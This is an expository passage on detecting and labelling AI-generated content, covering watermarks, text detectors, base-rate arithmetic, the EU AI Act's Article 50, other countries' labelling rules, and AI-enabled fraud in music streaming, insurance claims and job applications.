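| Changes to the picture | SynthID marks found | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, strongest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

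Google ran these tests itself, and they simulate what happens to pictures online instead of sending them through real platforms. They also leave out deliberate attacks on the mark. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult. They worry about forgery as well as removal, since a false mark could discredit a genuine photo. One safeguard they suggest is to accept a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint of something the AI produced.

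Google opened its detector for images, video and audio to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that it recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, expects Apple's models to follow soon. The site warns that finding no watermark does not rule out AI.

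The value of a clean result, where the detector finds no mark, depends mainly on how many AI systems add the mark. Suppose half of all pictures come from AI, 70% of those carry a mark, and the detector finds the mark 99.7% of the time. Out of 10,000 pictures, about 1,510 AI pictures and 5,000 human ones come back clean, so 23% of the clean pictures are from AI. A perfect detector would barely change this, because 1,500 of the 1,510 never had a mark. If AI made 90% of all pictures, 73% of the clean ones would be from AI.

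### Detectors for unmarked content

A detector works without the AI company's cooperation. Developers train it on many texts written by people and by AI until it can tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines these estimates to label the whole text "AI", "mixed" or "human".

General AI models can now detect AI-written text without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to list revealing features, quote examples, weigh the evidence and estimate how much of the text AI had produced. On a collection of more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the entirely AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini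 flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but another test also found few false alarms. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the previous version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

Such large samples are necessary to establish a low error rate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200.

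The results are less impressive outside English and for mixed work:

- Pangram 4 caught only 71% of AI texts in other languages.
- When AI had written or polished a person's ideas, the best model tested by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose 81% of the time. Some of these texts differed from the human original by only a few words, so it is debatable whether every miss was a mistake.
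- Detectors can disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI.
- Treating "mixed" as proof of AI causes more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms when the detectors' verdict was "AI" but many more when "mixed" also counted.

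Detection of AI writing has so far improved as models have improved. On the sample that Desai and colleagues used to compare models over time, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 with 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 94%. Detection could still fall behind, because it relies on differences between human and AI writing that Dathathri and colleagues warned in 2024 may shrink as models improve. The tests above also mostly used ordinary AI text, and somebody who sells AI books as human work has a reason to make them harder to detect.

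Checks have also become cheap. Pangram charges about 38 cents to check a 750-word text, or about $45 for a 90,000-word novel, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can check a 750-word text for less than 3 cents. In the checking game, a check costing 2 left 5% of items fake, and one costing 0.38 would leave about 1%. The Authors Guild's view that no reliable test for AI text exists therefore looks out of date for English books written entirely by AI, though it is still partly right for books that AI has polished.

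A positive result shows that a text resembles AI writing much more than human writing, and a negative one shows the reverse, but neither shows how the text was actually written. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was ridiculed for doing so. The author was cleared of misconduct and went on to win the overall prize. Today's models would give Granta a better answer, but an accused author would still need drafts or witnesses to disprove a positive result.

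### What people can tell on their own

Most people are far worse at identifying AI-generated content than the best software. The median score in Chen and colleagues' picture test was 60%, and buyers in the games experiment could not tell the two kinds of game apart. People also tend to assume that work they like was made by a human, so they will probably do worse as AI work improves.

A score of 60% is also less useful than it sounds. Suppose half of all pictures are AI-made, and a viewer correctly identifies 60% of the AI pictures and 60% of the human ones. Then 40% of the pictures the viewer accepts as human are AI-made.

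### Why a "human-made" badge weakens as AI output grows

Even a good detector's results depend on how much of the content AI made. Take a detector that catches 95% of AI items and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. For 10,000 items, the results are:

| AI share of all items | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Human share of flagged items | AI items passed | Human items passed | AI share of passed items |
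|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 98 | 34% | 10 | 9,702 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 1% | 250 | 4,950 | 5% |
| 90% | 8,550 | 10 | 0.1% | 450 | 990 | 31% |

With the same detector, a third of accusations are false when AI work is rare, and nearly all are correct when it is common. But as AI work becomes more common, passing the detector becomes weaker evidence that a person made the item. If a shop gave a "human-made" badge to everything that passed, 1 badge in 1,000 would be wrong when AI work was rare, and almost 1 in 3 when it was common.

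Better detectors have largely solved the problem of false accusations for fully AI-written English text, but they still miss too much AI text when most items are AI-made. If 2% of items were AI-made, a detector that catches 97% of AI items and wrongly flags 0.01% of human ones would be wrong about roughly 0.5% of the items it flagged. If 90% were AI-made, 21% of the items it passed would still be AI-made. To keep that figure below 5%, it would have to catch 99.4% of AI items.

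A badge scheme can do better by discouraging fakes from applying. Rejection alone doesn't deter someone who can produce another item for nothing, but a small deposit might. If a badge on a fake is worth 50 and the detector catches 95% of fakes, a deposit of 3 is enough to make cheating unprofitable:

0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 3 = −0.35

An honest applicant would lose the deposit 1% of the time, at an average cost of 0.03. But if determined cheats could lower the catch rate to 50%, the deposit would have to exceed 50. A detector's catch rate against people trying to fool it therefore matters more for a badge than its score on ordinary AI text.

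People who are checked often are also more likely to be falsely accused at least once. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* calls even a 1% error rate too high for many uses, including education. At that rate, a student who honestly writes 20 essays would have an 18% chance of at least one false accusation if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one of a student's essays may flag others written in the same style. Dathathri and colleagues note that detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers.

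### Who pays, and which origin to prove

The methods put their costs on different people:

| Method | Who does the work | Cost to honest human makers | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record of human work | The maker | Equipment, effort and often anonymity | Dishonest makers whom a signer trusts |
| AI watermark | The AI company | None, unless they use AI to edit or translate | Users of AI systems that add no mark |
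| Detector | The buyer, platform or certifier | Occasional false accusations | Makers of AI work that resembles human work |

The Next Web objects that Claude's watermark catches honest users and misses deliberate cheats. Any mark that lowers a product's value has this problem, because the person holding the file would rather be without it. But if buyers pay more for human work, its maker wants to keep proof of human origin attached and will replace it if a platform strips it out. Such proof also doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate. And if most honest makers had it, buyers would start to infer something from its absence, just as they did from a missing certificate in the illustration market.

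The main difficulty is proving that a person did the work. A camera can sign a photo when it is taken, but no instrument records a person having an idea. Writing software can log every keystroke, which doesn't show where the words came from. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person can add their own signature to a C2PA record, separate from the software's. For a novel, this amounts to the Authors Guild's signed declaration in a form that is harder to alter. Trusted timestamps on drafts would add some evidence because an author cannot backdate them, although a patient cheat could prepare false drafts in advance.

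An author's style can also be evidence of who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, given only the text, could name the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well. But it could name fewer than 2% of the writers it said it did not know at all, so the method is least useful to new authors, who have no reputation to rely on. It is also unclear how well the method would distinguish a famous author from a good AI imitation.

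The same ability to identify writers threatens people who need to stay anonymous. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had ever been public. A whistleblower or an anonymous reviewer may be unable to sign a record of human origin without giving up the anonymity that made it possible to write. If buyers and platforms came to treat unsigned work as AI-made, much of the harm would fall on these honest writers.

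## Writing a labelling rule for AI-generated content

Sellers usually know whether they used AI, while buyers have to guess or pay for a check. A labelling rule requires the seller, or someone else who knows, to disclose it. Whoever writes the rule has to decide what triggers the duty to disclose, who has that duty, whether people or only machines can read the label, who is exempt and how to penalise those who don't comply. The EU made these choices in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to an older economic argument, no such rule should be needed.

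### Why silence does not give AI work away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers who can prove their quality will reveal it without being forced to. Suppose five studios use AI for none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their work, and buyers who knew this would value their pictures at 100, 85, 70, 55 and 40. If no studio discloses its AI use, buyers pay the average of 70, so the studio that uses no AI gains by proving it. The average for the remaining studios then falls to 62.5, so the studio that uses AI for a quarter of its work gains by disclosing too.

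| Studios still silent | Price of a picture from a silent studio | What the best of them gets by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 70 | 100 |
| Four | 62.50 | 85 |
| Three | 55 | 70 |
| Two | 47.50 | 55 |
| One | 40 | 40 |

Eventually, only the studio that uses AI for everything has no reason to disclose how much it uses, so buyers know that a studio that doesn't disclose uses AI for everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

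This depends on whether studios can prove their claims. If buyers cannot verify them, all five studios can claim to use no AI, and buyers go back to paying 70. If proof is available but costs 20, the first two studios still disclose. The third would keep only 50 after paying for proof, so it stays silent and gets 55.

A photo may also lack a signed record for innocent reasons, because genuine photos often lose theirs online. And people tend to infer too little when information is withheld. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, players with unfavourable information often withheld it, and the players who received nothing guessed that the hidden information was better than it was.

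A law can require sellers to disclose AI use that they would never volunteer, but someone still has to prove that a seller who disclosed nothing used AI.

### Who must mark and who must label

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark the sound, images, video and text their systems produce so that machines can detect that AI generated them. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

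A deepfake is an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, things, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. In the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, "existing" includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic photo of an invented street can count as a deepfake. Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety and scientific or cultural developments that people may debate.

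| Item made or changed with AI | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| A novel | Yes | No |
| A public leaflet on medicine doses | Yes | Yes, unless a qualified person reviewed it and somebody is legally responsible for it |
| A fake video of a politician's speech | Yes | Yes |
| The same video in an obvious satire | Yes | Yes, but in a way that does not spoil the work |
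| An article after a spelling check | No | No |
| Computer code | No | No |

Article 50 therefore mainly protects people from mistaking invented events for real ones and from relying on public information that no human has checked. It does little to help a reader who wants a novel written by a person.

Private users have no duty to label. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media falls outside the Act, though a person who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a deployer. This is a large gap, because a hobbyist may mislead viewers as badly as a company. An earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines seemed to narrow the gap. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read that draft as possibly covering individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest.

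Platforms that only host other people's content are generally not deployers either. The largest platforms have separate duties concerning deepfakes under the Digital Services Act. A deployer can use a platform's labelling tool to comply with Article 50.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a method. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It has one part for providers and another for deployers, and companies can sign either or both.

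Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the Code and the Commission's guidelines, describes the marking required of those who sign the Code's provider part. Images, sound, video and text files such as PDFs need both a signed record and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of a signed record, although the Code does not name it.

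Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. For plain text, they may limit access to verified experts such as researchers and fact-checkers until detection becomes more reliable. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

Under the deployer part, a company can use a standard EU icon showing the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. A video needs the label at the start, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and an audio recording needs a short spoken notice. Publishers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools.

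The European Commission's non-binding guidelines let a provider use a single marking method if it meets all the legal requirements. This option may be of little use in practice, since Garina notes that no single method currently does. The main benefit of signing the Code is legal certainty, because the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that do not sign must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

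The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the provider part and 219 the deployer part, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images, Bulgari, many small agencies and some Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The image company Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list, but the law also applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output.

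### Exceptions that buyers cannot check

Providers need not mark the result when AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user supplied. Orrick lists spelling corrections, noise reduction and minor cropping as standard editing. Summaries, translations and added or removed objects go beyond it. If Claude translated a novelist's book, the provider would therefore have to mark the translation, but the novelist would not have to put a visible label on the cover.

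Some edits are harder to classify. Orrick's summary lists blurring a face both as a standard edit and as a change too substantial for the other exception. A provider needs only one of the two exceptions, so the blurred photo seems not to need marking, but a small difference in how a company describes its tool could change that.

The exception for reviewed text matters most to publishers. It applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to reject the text controls it. A spelling check is not enough. A person or company must also hold legal responsibility for publishing the text. The exception suits readers who care more about accuracy and accountability than about who typed the words, but it does not help those who want human writing for its own sake.

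But the review is itself a credence attribute. A reader who sees no label cannot tell whether a doctor checked the leaflet for an hour, an editor glanced at it for a minute, or the publisher broke the law. Only an inspection of the publisher's records could show which of these happened.

### What a fine can deter

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, under *Chapter XII* of the Act. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement.

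These limits are severe for large companies and mild for small ones. A company with a turnover of 2 billion euros faces a fine of up to 60 million, while a studio with a turnover of 400,000 faces at most 12,000. If the studio has a 1% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most 120 euros, so it would gain by leaving off any label that it expected to cost it more than that in lost sales.

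Hidden watermarks could help an authority detect unlabelled AI-generated content. If it finds one in an unlabelled leaflet, it can ask the publisher to say who reviewed the text. But a publisher that wants to hide its use of AI can choose a system that adds no watermark, so enforcement against small deployers depends partly on enforcement against providers.

It is too early to judge the results. AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. Content made before 2 August needs no label, so for years a deepfake may be unlabelled because it was made before that date.

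### Rules that make platforms responsible

China gives platforms a much larger role. Its labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put hidden labels in the metadata of the files they generate and visible labels on content that could confuse the public. Users who publish AI content must declare it. Platforms check for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the item is AI-generated. If only the user has declared it, they say that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but they find other traces of AI, they say that they suspect it is AI-generated.

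These three levels show viewers how strong the evidence is, which a single "AI" label does not. The Chinese measures also deliberately allow a service to supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for an unlabelled file and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The service must then keep a record for at least six months.

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic sound, images and video. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and prominently label synthetic content. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this. A platform that knowingly lets users break the rules can lose its protection from liability for what they post.

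California's AI Transparency Act applies mainly to large AI companies. An amendment in October 2025 moved its start date to 2 August 2026 and set duties for large platforms to begin in 2027 and for camera makers in 2028.

| | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Form | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All AI output for marks, deepfakes and some public-interest text for labels | Providers and professional users | Hidden marks and visible labels | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |
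| China | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | AI services, users and platforms | Hidden and visible labels | Penalties under existing laws |
| India | Realistic synthetic images, sound and video | Mainly platforms, with user declarations | Visible labels and metadata | Loss of protection from liability |
| California | AI images, sound and video, but not text | AI services with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation, for each day it lasts |

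Platforms can inspect millions of items with the same software and reach private users whom Article 50 leaves out. But a platform threatened with liability may label anything doubtful as AI-generated, and its mistakes would harm honest human makers. It may also have its own reasons to want less disclosure.

### Why creators hide AI and platforms may let them

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that earns a share of its creators' revenue. The platform first decides whether to require creators to disclose AI use and sets a penalty for hiding it. Creators then choose whether to make their work themselves, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and hide it. Finally, viewers see the content and any label, and decide how much attention to give the content.

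Human work has a value of 1 and AI work a value of *v*, which can be higher or lower. Viewers who know that AI made an item give it only a fraction *f* of its value, and this fraction differs between creators. If the platform catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers also multiply the value by a trust factor *k*, and the creator pays a penalty *p*. Detection succeeds with probability β. Before the platform's commission and production costs, the creator therefore earns:

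- *fv* by disclosing
- β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v* by hiding

Take a detector that works 60% of the time and a trust factor of 0.8, which Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations, and let AI work be worth 1.5. Without a penalty, two creators whose viewers differ in how much they mind AI would earn:

| | Viewers keep 50% of the value | Viewers keep 90% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 0.75 | 1.35 |
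| Hide and get caught | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Hide and escape | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Hide, on average | 0.96 | 1.25 |

The first creator hides the use of AI and the second discloses it. A penalty above 0.35 would make the first creator disclose too, or return to human work if that paid better. Labels in this market therefore come mostly from creators whose audiences hardly mind AI, while creators whose audiences mind it more hide it. Creators with the most hostile audiences may avoid AI altogether.

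Wu and colleagues find that the platform is sometimes better off letting AI use stay hidden. It should set a high penalty for hiding AI use while AI work is only moderately valuable, lower the penalty as AI improves, and remove it once AI work is very valuable. The platform gains from a disclosure rule only when both the value of AI work and the savings from using it are moderate.

Better detection can then reduce the platform's profit. Suppose AI work is worth twice as much as human work and costs a tenth as much to make, with the other numbers as in the illustrations. All creators use AI, and the platform sets no penalty. If detection improves from 60% to 70%, average revenue per item falls from 1.31 to 1.20 under a disclosure rule. More viewers learn that AI made the work and lose interest, but creators keep using AI because it is cheap. Without a disclosure rule, only the platform adds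 labels, and revenue falls from 1.40 to 1.30. The platform takes a fixed share of revenue, so it loses in both cases. When AI work is poor, better detection can raise profit in a market without a disclosure rule because it discourages people from making such work.

The model also predicts that a disclosure rule always reduces creators' total profit. In the model, some creators give up AI to avoid the label, so the rule raises average content quality if AI work is worse than human work and can lower it if AI work is better.

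These results explain why a legislature might not want to leave labelling to platforms, since their profit does not include the value viewers place on knowing whether content is AI-generated. But the model depends on viewers believing that all unlabelled content is human-made. If viewers became more suspicious as hidden AI use spread, hiding it would be less profitable and unravelling could begin. Wu and colleagues also assume that human creators can always prove, at no cost, that they did not use AI.

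Whether creators hide their use of AI also depends on the detection rate. With no penalty and a 60% detection rate, they hide it if viewers would keep less than 77% of the value after learning of it. At 97%, which the best detectors now reach for text written entirely by AI, that threshold falls to 13%. The model therefore fits pictures without watermarks and human text polished with AI better than it fits English articles written entirely by AI.

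### What labels do to belief and trust

Labelling some items can change what people think of the unlabelled ones. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people false news headlines and put warnings on some of them. The warnings reduced belief in the headlines that carried them but made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate, apparently because people assumed those had been checked too.

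The effect does not always appear. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 study of labels modelled on nutritional information, in which false news without a label gained no credibility. Both studies concerned accuracy labels. A label about AI origin may work differently, since its absence gives viewers less reason to think an item is true.

Some extra trust in unlabelled items is also justified. In the earlier watermark example, AI images made up 50% of all pictures but only 23% of the unmarked ones. Viewers would still be wrong to assume that no unmarked picture is AI-generated, so rule-makers have a strong reason to publish estimates of how much AI content escapes labelling.

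Labelling content as AI-generated makes people more sceptical of it, even when it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Participants found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. It occurred because people assumed that AI had written the headlines without human supervision.

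Honest disclosure can also hurt the person who makes it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that people in 13 experiments had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who said nothing. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Suppose trust is worth 100 to a designer who stays silent and isn't exposed, 80 to one who discloses, and 60 to one who stays silent and is exposed. Silence is then the better choice on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%.

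The size of the loss depends on what the AI did. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which customers responded equally well to human and chatbot sales agents until they learned which was which, and then bought less from the chatbot. Messages from AI made people feel heard, but less so once they knew the source. Disclosing that a voice was cloned did not always reduce trust. A rule-maker cannot assume that labels that were harmless in one market will be harmless in another.

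### Who should carry the cost of honesty

The best argument for labels is that people may want to know what they are looking at, even if knowing makes them enjoy it less. The Commission gives a similar reason for requiring chatbots to identify themselves: it lets people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the answers. On this view, a fall in sales after labelling means that buyers had been paying for something they did not want, so it is not a harm to be avoided.

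A labelling rule also creates a basis for liability. A patient who follows a wrong dose in an AI-written leaflet may struggle to prove who made the mistake. But if the leaflet has no label, an authority can ask the publisher to name the person who reviewed it. A publisher that can't do so has broken the rule, and nobody needs to prove that a patient was harmed.

Critics reply that honest sellers bear most of the cost, because they label their work and lose buyers while dishonest sellers use the same tools and keep charging full price. This objection is serious wherever detection is weak, as it is for the studio with an expected fine of 120 euros. Putting the first duty on the AI company helps, because it has less to gain from any one lie and a regulator can inspect it. Requiring visible labels only where a mistake could do real damage also spares many honest sellers.

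Mixed work is harder to label. A writer may ask AI for an outline, write the chapter herself and have AI tighten every sentence. Readers are likely to greatly underestimate her share of the work if the chapter is labelled "AI", and to overestimate it if there is no label. Under the Code, companies can add a second layer that separates generated content from modified content. Altay and Gilardi found that people who see a label without such detail tend to assume AI did all the work, which supports including it.

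But viewers must learn each extra category. PPC Land reports that Meta signed the Code while warning that a growing number of different labels could overwhelm people. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, though the concern is reasonable. If nearly every photo on a phone has been partly processed by AI, viewers learn nothing from a label that appears on all of them.

For text, naming the person responsible for the content may be more useful than classifying how much of it AI wrote. Article 50's exception for reviewed text is a step in this direction, and requiring publishers to name the reviewer would be another. Buyers of novels or paintings who care about authorship itself would still need a voluntary label that human makers can qualify for.

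### When to label human work instead

As AI content spreads, the items that need an "AI" label become the majority. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all items, labelling an AI item costs *a*, and proving that a person made an item costs *h*. Labelling the human items is cheaper when (1 − *s*)*h* is less than *sa*, or

*s* > *h* / (*h* + *a*)

If software adds AI labels for 0.10 each and proving that a person made an item costs 2, labelling the human-made items is cheaper only if AI makes more than 95% of all items.

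Missing labels bring that point forward. Suppose 30% of AI items escape the AI label, but only 5% would get a false human label, and a buyer who takes an AI item for human work loses *L*. Labelling human work then costs less overall when

*s* > *h* / (*h* + *a* + 0.25*L*)

| Buyer's loss from a mistake | Switch point if proof costs 2 | Switch point if proof costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.5% |
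| 2 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 43% | 88% |
| 40 | 17% | 66% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the answer differs between markets. The switch comes early where buyers care a lot about human authorship and proof is cheap, but late for novels if proof means paying somebody to read drafts. At the 3D model marketplace CGTrader, where AI made 17.6% of recent uploads, labelling the AI-generated models would still be cheaper unless buyers lost a great deal from each mistake.

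The formula also assumes that every human maker needs a label. In practice, only those who can charge more for human work have to apply for one, so the switch costs less than the formula predicts.

Because sellers want buyers to see labels on human-made work, a bookshop or picture library could adopt them well before AI work becomes the majority. These labels work less well for news footage, because a bystander who films an explosion on an old phone has no signed record, and viewers who ignored all footage without one would miss real events. Videos that appear to show real events will therefore need AI labels even if most of them are fake.

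## Recognising fraud that cheap fakes make profitable

Labels help buyers who want to know where an item came from, but some cheats use fakes to claim payments instead of selling them. They might send an insurer a fake photo of a dented car, or an employer a receipt for a dinner that never took place. The insurer or employer often pays without checking the dent or the dinner. They rely on evidence that used to be costly to fake, and AI has removed most of that cost.

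### When evidence separates honest people from cheats

The economist Michael Spence described in 1973 when a signal of this kind works. If it brings its sender a benefit *B* and costs a good sender *cG* and a bad one *cB*, only the good one will send it when

*cG* ≤ *B* < *cB*

Suppose a tailored letter adds 15 to an applicant's expected earnings. A good programmer understands the job quickly, so writing the letter takes her time worth 5, while a weak programmer would need time worth 20. So only the good programmer writes one, and the employer can treat a tailored letter as a sign of skill.

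Now AI cuts both costs by 90%, to 0.50 and 2. The good programmer's cost is still a quarter of the weak one's, but both costs are below 15, so both write letters. If half of the applicants are good, half of the letters now come from good applicants, and the employer can't use a letter to tell good applicants from weak ones. Applicants may still have to send one, because a missing letter would look odd.

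A photo of a dented car used to separate honest drivers from cheats for a different reason. An honest driver already had the dent to photograph, while a cheat had to damage a car. AI can now fake the dent, which helps the cheat a great deal but not the honest driver. With letters, AI also helps honest people, such as a good programmer who writes poor English.

### Songs played by bots

Streaming services treat a play as a sign that somebody wanted to hear the song, and they pay musicians from a shared pot in proportion to plays. Suppose the pot is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so each play earns half a cent. If a fraudster's bots add 10 million plays, he collects about $47,600 and everyone else's payments fall by nearly 5%. The service pays out $1 million either way, so the musicians bear the loss, and they cannot tell from a slightly smaller payment that anyone has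 cheated.

Fraudsters can use bots to collect streaming royalties without AI-generated music, but a large number of plays for a few unknown songs is easy to notice. AI supplies enough songs to spread the plays thinly. According to a 2024 indictment, Michael Smith of North Carolina used tens of thousands of AI-generated songs for this purpose. Fortune (2024) reports that about 661,000 plays a day earned him $1.2 million a year, or about half a cent per play. Across 50,000 songs, that would be about 13 plays per song a day.

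The best figures on the scale of AI-generated music come from the streaming service Deezer, which runs its own detector. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new uploads* reports that Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and nearly 75,000 by April 2026. Deezer's own *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the number at nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

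On Deezer, 8% of all plays were fraudulent in 2025, according to the company's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). If AI tracks had 3% of plays that year and 85% of those were fake, they accounted for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points. At least two thirds of the fake plays therefore went to other music, and a service that looked only for AI songs would miss most of the fraud.

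Listening data provides better warning signs, such as an unknown artist with a large catalogue whose tracks all get a similar, modest number of plays, when hardly anyone searches for the artist by name. AI origin alone is a poor sign, because real people play AI music too. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57% of users have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, although 74% think they have none.

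Deezer removes fraudulent plays before it divides up royalties. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete AI tracks that fraudsters had used, along with any AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. It says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At 90,000 uploads of each kind a day, that would be about 180 missed AI tracks and fewer than nine wrongly flagged human ones. These are Deezer's own figures, and it sells the detector to other companies.

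Distributors, which deliver musicians' songs to streaming services, can also stop fraudsters earlier. In September 2026 the record industry's trade body, IFPI, announced an agreement on this with companies including Universal and Sony (Fielding, 2026, *Music distributors agree to new anti-fraud measures*). Schlinger (2026) describes it as a five-point plan in *Musikindustrie will Streaming Fraud auf Vertriebsebene eindämmen*. However, some key distributors had not joined, according to Houghton (2026) in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*. A fraudster needs only one distributor with weak checks, so these gaps could undo much of what the others achieve.

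### Photos and receipts for insurance, refunds and expenses

Insurers began to accept photos instead of sending an inspector because most claims are honest and inspections are slow. A cheat who wanted a photo of a crash used to have to stage the crash or find an old picture that fitted. Now he can add damage to a picture of his undamaged car.

The British insurer Aviva detected a record £233 million of fraud in 2025. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports more claims with AI-generated images or altered documents, especially for cars. The value of the fraudulent motor claims Aviva uncovered rose by 39%, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Fraudsters turn to AI to fake motor claims*. Cheats also moved from staged collisions towards exaggerated damage, repair costs and injuries. Under Spence's condition, we would expect this shift if AI made exaggeration easier,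 but Aviva's figures don't show that AI caused it.

These figures also do not show how much of the fraud involved AI, and neither does the industry's total for 2024, which Insurance Business' *Insurance fraud in UK climbs to record £1.16 billion* takes from the Association of British Insurers. All these figures count only the fraud that insurers found, so an increase can mean more cheating, larger claims or better detection.

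The evidence on receipts is even weaker. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* mentions one insurer that had seen a surge in fraudulent receipt images, but it gives no number, and SAS sells software to detect such images. That is a reason for a finance department to test its own records, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The most useful warning sign is that a claim leaves no trace outside the files the claimant sent. A real crash usually involves a garage, another driver or a recovery truck, and a real dinner leaves a card payment. The best response is to ask for evidence the claimant doesn't control. An employer can match receipts with card records, and an insurer can pay the garage directly. A shop can ask for a broken vase back before giving a refund. Returning it takes an honest customer some time and postage, but a cheat would have to produce a broken vase to send.

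Physical inspection still makes sense for large claims. Aviva blocked over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth more than £60 million in the first half of 2025, or about £10,000 each. By the rule from the checking game, a £150 inspection is worthwhile if more than 1.5% of claims of that size are false. For £300 claims, more than half would have to be false. Insurers are therefore most likely to keep relying on photos for small claims, so cheats take the least risk by faking photos for those.

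### Job letters that no longer show effort

The clearest evidence that AI has broken a signal comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies short proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small tasks. The data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Most jobs would take a few hours or days, and budgets ranged from $30 to $250.

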